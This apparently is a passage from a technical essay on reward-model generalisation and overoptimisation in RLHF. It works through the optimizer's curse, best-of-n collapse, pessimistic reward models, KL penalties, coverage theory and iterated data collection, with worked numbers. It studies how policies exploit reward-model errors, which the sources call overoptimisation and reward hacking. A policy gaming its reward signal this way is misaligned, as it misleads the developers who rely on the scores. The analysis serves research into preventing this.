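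Other results mix several changes. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains reward models on one dataset and tests them on others, without using any examples from the new datasets. The datasets differ in prompts, response styles and annotation methods, so the design tests overall transfer rather than the effect of a new generating policy. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), reports that accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when random words replaced some of the words in the responses. An ordinary policy would not make such replacements, and they may damage the qualities that made one response better.

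The survey also cites an accuracy drop of up to 7% on another policy's responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reports this figure as the largest of five shortfalls in accuracy of a reward model derived from a policy trained by direct preference optimisation, compared with an ordinary reward model. Four of the five settings also changed the prompts. The other setting, which is more relevant here, kept UltraFeedback's prompts but used new responses from two versions of Llama 3 8B, which GPT-4 judged with the procedure used for the original dataset. The ordinary reward model was more accurate on these new pairs. No reward model in this test had trained on Llama 3's responses, so the test cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar pairs from that of harder ones.

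Their tests across datasets allow a rough separation. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary reward models based on Gemma 2B.

| Training data | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

The model trained on UltraFeedback is about 20 points less accurate on HH-RLHF than on its own test data. But even the model trained on HH-RLHF is only 70.4% accurate on HH-RLHF, so about 7 of those 20 points probably reflect harder or noisier pairs. The other 12 or so reflect differences in the training data, including the prompts and raters. On Chatbot Arena, the model trained on UltraFeedback is as accurate as the one trained on Arena's own data, perhaps because UltraFeedback is about 15 times as large. Training data from other generating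 models can therefore be as useful as data from the models that wrote the test responses.

None of these comparisons changes only the model that wrote the training responses. A researcher could change only that model by having two policies answer the same prompts, giving both sets of answers to the same pool of raters, and training a reward model on each set. Testing both reward models on new pairs from each policy would show how much accuracy depends on the policy itself.

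A reward model's accuracy also imperfectly predicts how well it works in policy training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies with successive versions of the same judge, a four-billion-parameter language model that reasons before giving a verdict. The version most accurate on fixed test data did not necessarily produce the best policy.

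## Training a policy toward unjudged responses

Policy training raises the probability of responses that the reward model scores highly, whereas accuracy on test data weights every response equally. A response can score highly because people would like it or because the reward model overestimates it, and large overestimates are most likely among responses that nobody has judged.

### Picking the highest score

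Decision analysts call the underlying effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, study decisions in which someone ranks several alternatives by their estimated values. In their illustration, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average. With 30 alternatives, the overestimate is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

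The effect is stronger for unjudged responses because the errors in their scores are larger. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible responses, all with a true reward of zero. People have judged 95 of them so often that the score errors for those responses have a standard deviation of 0.2. Nobody has judged the other five, and their score errors have a standard deviation of 1. Only 5% of the responses are unjudged, but one of them has the highest score about 84% of the time.

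Training does no harm in this example because all the responses are equally good, but it does harm if the unfamiliar responses are worse. Suppose 95% of a policy's responses are of a familiar kind, which the reward model scores correctly at 1. The other 5% are of an unfamiliar kind with a true reward of 0, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The developer uses best-of-n sampling, drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

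| Responses drawn | Chance that the chosen one is unfamiliar | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 7.7% | 1.04 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 55% | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 98% | 1.96 | 0.02 |

Choosing the higher-scoring of two sampled responses usually discards the worse one, so true reward rises. Among hundreds of samples, the reward model almost always overrates some unfamiliar response enough for it to outscore the familiar ones. The score then keeps rising while true reward falls sharply, which is called overoptimisation.

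Whether errors in a reward model's scores do harm depends on how they relate to the responses that optimisation favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes, for example, that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n sampling picks the same responses.

Even random scoring errors do not necessarily make quality fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) analyze the case where errors are independent of true reward and both are normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, true reward still rises with the score, but only by half a unit on average for each unit of score. Since true reward fell in their experiments, they conclude that something other than this simple kind of error was involved. Errors that are larger on worse, unfamiliar responses, as in the table, would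 be enough to cause the fall.

### Overoptimisation experiments

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy, so a reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models trained on the labels, and the researchers then optimised policies against those smaller models. The gold score at first rose and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed

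R = d × (α − βd), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_init).

Here π_init is the policy before optimisation, and α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The formula peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Reward models trained on more comparisons led to better gold scores and less overoptimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

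The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a formula similar to the one Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also describes how win rates, as judged by GPT-4, change under direct preference optimisation and related methods. An April 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

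Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the effect depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. For any other response, the best estimate of its reward is still μ, so a policy gains nothing on average by choosing it. The gain over a base policy that ignores reward is therefore at most

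σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the policy's KL divergence from the base policy, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). If p is 1% and M is 300,000, the limit is 4.2σ, and divergence beyond 8.7 nats does not raise it. With ten times as many comparisons, the limit is still only 4.7σ.

This model leaves out generalisation between responses, because the rewards are independent. A real reward model extrapolates from judged responses to unjudged ones instead of giving every unjudged response the average score. Extrapolation can raise the gain above this limit or steer the policy toward poor responses.

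Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then optimised against each one with best-of-n sampling for n up to 8,192. The highest true reward was close to linear in √log M. For the smallest reward model, a line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and a line in log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small for their test to separate the two. With noise-free labels, √log M fitted better for the two larger reward models. Under either formula, each tenfold increase in data raises the highest true reward by no more than the previous one did.

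### What each remedy assumes

Sachdeva and colleagues prove theorems about actions that the old policy never takes, and they describe three ways to learn without rewards for those actions. A developer can forbid the unsupported actions, extrapolate rewards to them, or limit how much probability the new policy gives them. The table has four rows because extrapolation comes in two versions.

| Remedy | Counterpart for language models | Assumption about the missing judgments |
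|---|---|---|
| Forbid unsupported responses | Choosing among draws from the reference policy | The developer can do without them |
| Extrapolate from recorded rewards | An ordinary reward model | They follow the same pattern as the recorded ones |
| Fill in the lowest reward | A pessimistic reward model | They are bad, or it is safer to act as if they were |
| Limit how far the policy moves | A KL penalty | Errors are small enough for limited exposure to limit the damage |

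Forbidding unsupported responses works if the reference policy already writes good ones often enough. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study a system that draws k responses from a reference policy and has to pick an acceptable one. If at least a tenth of the policy's responses are acceptable, 47 draws include one with a probability of at least 99%. They also prove when a finite number of judged draws is enough to learn how to pick an acceptable response. The class of possible reward functions must be limited in flexibility, meaning that there is a largest number of response pairs for which the class contains every possible pattern of one good and one bad response per pair.

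This remedy still allows rare responses that nobody has judged. In the best-of-n example, the policy generates all the candidates itself, but quality collapses anyway. Forbidding responses can also exclude good ones. This approach performed poorly in Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments on an image dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset, and they suspect that it often removed the best actions.

Extrapolation can find good responses that are missing from the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, each with two features: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose reward is a weighted sum of the features and people have compared only the first two responses. If (½, ½) is better than (1, 0) by 1 unit, then (0, 1) must be better than (1, 0) by 2 units, so training can rightly move the policy towards a response that nobody has judged.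 But the straight line fitted to answer length extrapolates in the same way, and it gives a 400-word answer a high score even though its true quality is zero.

In Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments, predicting the missing rewards from recorded ones tended to work better than assuming the lowest reward. They recommend limiting the policy instead, because that method performed consistently well and does not depend on a predictive model that might be misspecified.

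### Filling in low ratings

Some recommender systems fill in a low rating for items that a user has not rated. This makes statistical sense when people choose what to rate, because a missing rating is then evidence of a low opinion, but the evidence is weak if most ratings are missing anyway. If each rating from one to five stars were equally common, the recording rates estimated for the LaunchCast database would imply an average of 4.4 stars for recorded ratings and 2.9 for missing ones, so filling in one star for every missing rating would be far too low.

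In preference data, once the text of a response is known, its absence from the policy's samples is not evidence that people would rate it poorly. However, a text's low probability under the policy can suggest poor quality if the developer trained the policy well. Sachdeva and colleagues expect data-collection systems to protect users by avoiding poor actions. A low score is therefore a good guess for unsampled gibberish, but not for other responses that the policy could just as easily have written.

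The Bradley–Terry model also has no lowest reward to fill in, since only differences between rewards matter. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, deal with this by measuring scores relative to a reference policy. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

[average score of the best-of-n policy − average score of the reference policy] + β × preference loss.

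The best-of-n policy picks the sampled response that the current reward model scores highest, so the bracketed term lowers the scores of responses that optimisation would choose. The preference loss keeps the reward model consistent with the recorded judgments. If two reward models fit those judgments equally well, PET favours the one that predicts less improvement.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, with a language model judging each policy's summaries against ones that people had written.

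| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL | Win rate without penalty | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a very poor policy, while the pessimistic one led to the best policy in the table. That policy had moved very far from the reference, so a large divergence is not harmful in itself. But its win rate was only 0.6 percentage points higher than that of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and a penalty, so in this test pessimism mostly replaced the penalty rather than improving on it.

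The theorem guarantees only that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover, provided that the class of reward models contains people's true rewards. If the best responses are of a kind that nobody has judged, PET may give them low scores and the policy may never produce them.

### A small divergence and a large error

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point but does not correct the reward model's scores. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

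A penalty on average divergence is a weak limit on individual responses. Suppose a certain kind of response has probability 10^(−9) under the reference policy, and a new policy writes it 10% of the time but otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions. The divergence is

0.1 × log(0.1/10^(−9)) + 0.9 × log 0.9 ≈ 1.75 nats.

Best-of-16 sampling has a slightly larger divergence, about 1.84 nats by the standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. Yet it can make a response at most 16 times as likely as before, whereas the new policy has made this kind of response 100 million times as likely. Song and colleagues show that the largest possible ratio of new to old probability grows exponentially with the divergence, and conclude that bounded divergence alone does not guarantee a good policy.

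If the reward model overestimates the reward for this kind of response by 10 units and is otherwise perfect, its mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is only 10^(−7), which no realistic test would detect. On the new policy's responses, its average overestimate is one unit.

Whether training leads to such a policy depends on the penalty's weight, τ. If all other responses score zero, the optimal policy writes the overestimated kind of response about 0.002% of the time when τ is 1, about 33% of the time when τ is 0.5, and almost always when τ is 0.1. A strong enough penalty therefore prevents the problem, but a developer can't tell how strong to make it without knowing the size of the overestimate.

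### Coverage for direct and online training

Coverage describes how much more likely a new policy can make a response than the policy that generated the data. Song and colleagues use it to compare direct preference optimisation with online reinforcement learning against a reward model. They assume that the reference policy generated the data. Global coverage means that

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

for every policy π and every response. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. That limit is never larger than the global one and may be much smaller.

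Direct preference optimisation needs global coverage because its loss includes only the recorded responses. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference policy produces the first two half the time each and never produces the third. A policy that produces them 25%, 25% and 50% of the time has the same loss as the reference policy, because the loss depends only on how the odds between the two recorded responses have changed. Yet half its output is a response that nobody has judged, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. Song and colleagues prove that whenever global coverage fails, some policy can fit the data accurately and still be infinitely bad by the standard objective, though they do not prove that training would always find such a policy.

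Online reinforcement learning would generate the third response during training and apply the KL penalty to it. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the resulting policy's divergence is at most 2R/τ, so local coverage is enough. In both cases, the policy falls short of the best possible policy by at most a constant times C × √ε, where C is the relevant coverage limit and ε is the mean squared error of the rewards on the reference policy's responses.

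The guarantee for online training can still be very loose. With scores between −5 and 5 and τ equal to 0.1, it allows a divergence of up to 100 nats, so the ratio for a single response can be extremely large. A language model without truncated sampling also satisfies global coverage, because no response has probability zero, but the constant C can be huge. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, covering a policy that always gives that answer requires a C of about 10^30.

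Some of the advantage of online training is available without new judgments. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty, calculated from fresh, unlabelled samples, to direct preference optimisation. On a summarisation task with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats.

### Collecting the missing judgments

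A developer can also pay people to judge the responses that training has made likely. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this. In each round, a seven-billion-parameter reward model, in place of people, compared the responses the latest policy gave to each of 1,000 instructions. They then trained a small reward model on the comparisons and used it to train a policy.

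After one round, true reward turned negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at that distance, even when the reward model used only the latest round's data, so the improvement did not come only from having more comparisons. Pooling the data from all four rounds worked best. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting each round's policy from the original fine-tuned model was also safer, since policies that had already overoptimised were hard to repair.

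*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why new rounds can help so much. The first batch of judgments moves the policy a little closer to the optimal one. The improved policy writes more of the responses that matter, so its next batch is more informative. With these repeated rounds, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows like C × log(1/ε), where C measures how poorly the initial policy may cover the optimal one. In the worst case, a method that uses only the initial policy's responses needs a number of comparisons that grows like C/ε². If ε is 0.01, C is multiplied by about 4.6 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

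Both formulas contain C, so poor initial coverage still increases the amount of data needed, even with new rounds. For the result to hold, the size of every batch, including the first, must exceed a threshold that depends on C, which can grow exponentially with the distance between the initial policy and the optimal one. If the initial policy almost never writes the best kind of response, the developer may not be able to afford a large enough first batch. The theory also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and policies that depend in a simple way on a known list of features.

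Deliberate exploration can reduce this drawback. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that popular methods need data spread evenly over all prompts and responses, which is extremely hard to achieve with so many possible responses. They recommend pessimism when the data are fixed and exploration when people can judge new responses. In their online method, one policy is trained for high reward, while a variant of it explores.

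Kim and colleagues go further and choose which features to sample before training starts. Their design spreads the comparisons so that no combination of features is poorly measured. In theory, the design removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. But the developer has to know which features are relevant and be able to produce responses that have them.

Sampling from several models is simpler. If a second model supplies a tenth of the pool, no response can be more than ten times as likely under that model as in the pool. For example, if the second model writes a certain kind of response 20% of the time, at least 2% of the pool will be of that kind, even if the first model never writes it. The benefit depends on how different the models are, and models that learned from similar texts and judgments may all leave out the same kinds of responses.

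### A random-response test

The LaunchCast researchers learned what the missing ratings looked like by asking listeners to rate randomly chosen songs. An equivalent test for preference data would need responses chosen by a rule unrelated to the policy's training. Strings drawn uniformly at random would be gibberish, so a developer would first have to build a catalogue of readable responses to sample from.

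For each prompt, the catalogue could include answers by people, answers from different organisations' models, and versions edited to change their correctness, tone or length. The developer would fix the catalogue before looking at any reward scores or probabilities, then draw responses from it uniformly at random. The same raters would compare both these responses and fresh ones from the data-collecting policy with a fixed reference answer to each prompt, without knowing where any response came from. The reference answer is needed because comparing catalogue responses only with each other would not show whether they were better or worse as a group than the policy's. The developer would keep a record of every judgment, including ties.

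The results would show how much worse the reward model's predictions are for catalogue responses than for the policy's own. With 1,000 comparisons in each group, the standard error of a win rate is at most about 1.6 percentage points. Some catalogue responses would score very highly, and their judged win rates would show whether high scores outside the policy's usual range are trustworthy. To get enough of these responses, the developer could sample high-scoring ones more often and correct for this by weighting the judgments using the known sampling probabilities.

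This test would measure how well a reward model extrapolates to random responses, whereas the LaunchCast study used random songs to show the effect of listeners' choices about what to rate. A reward model can extrapolate poorly even when judgments are missing at random (MAR). The test's result would depend on what the catalogue contains.

Aouad and colleagues collected data that satisfy part of this design. They paired 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts without regard to reward, and their gold model labelled every pair. They also scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts, whether or not a smaller reward model scored them highly. But every response came from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, and no person judged any of them. The equivalent for LaunchCast would be to pick random songs from the station's playlist and have a computer program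 rate them.

PRISM comes closer in other ways, since people made the judgments and the responses came from many models. But developers had trained those models to write answers people would want, so the responses they had all learned to avoid would still be missing. Adding edited and human-written answers to such a dataset, and sending a random selection to the same raters, would bring it much closer to a random-response test.
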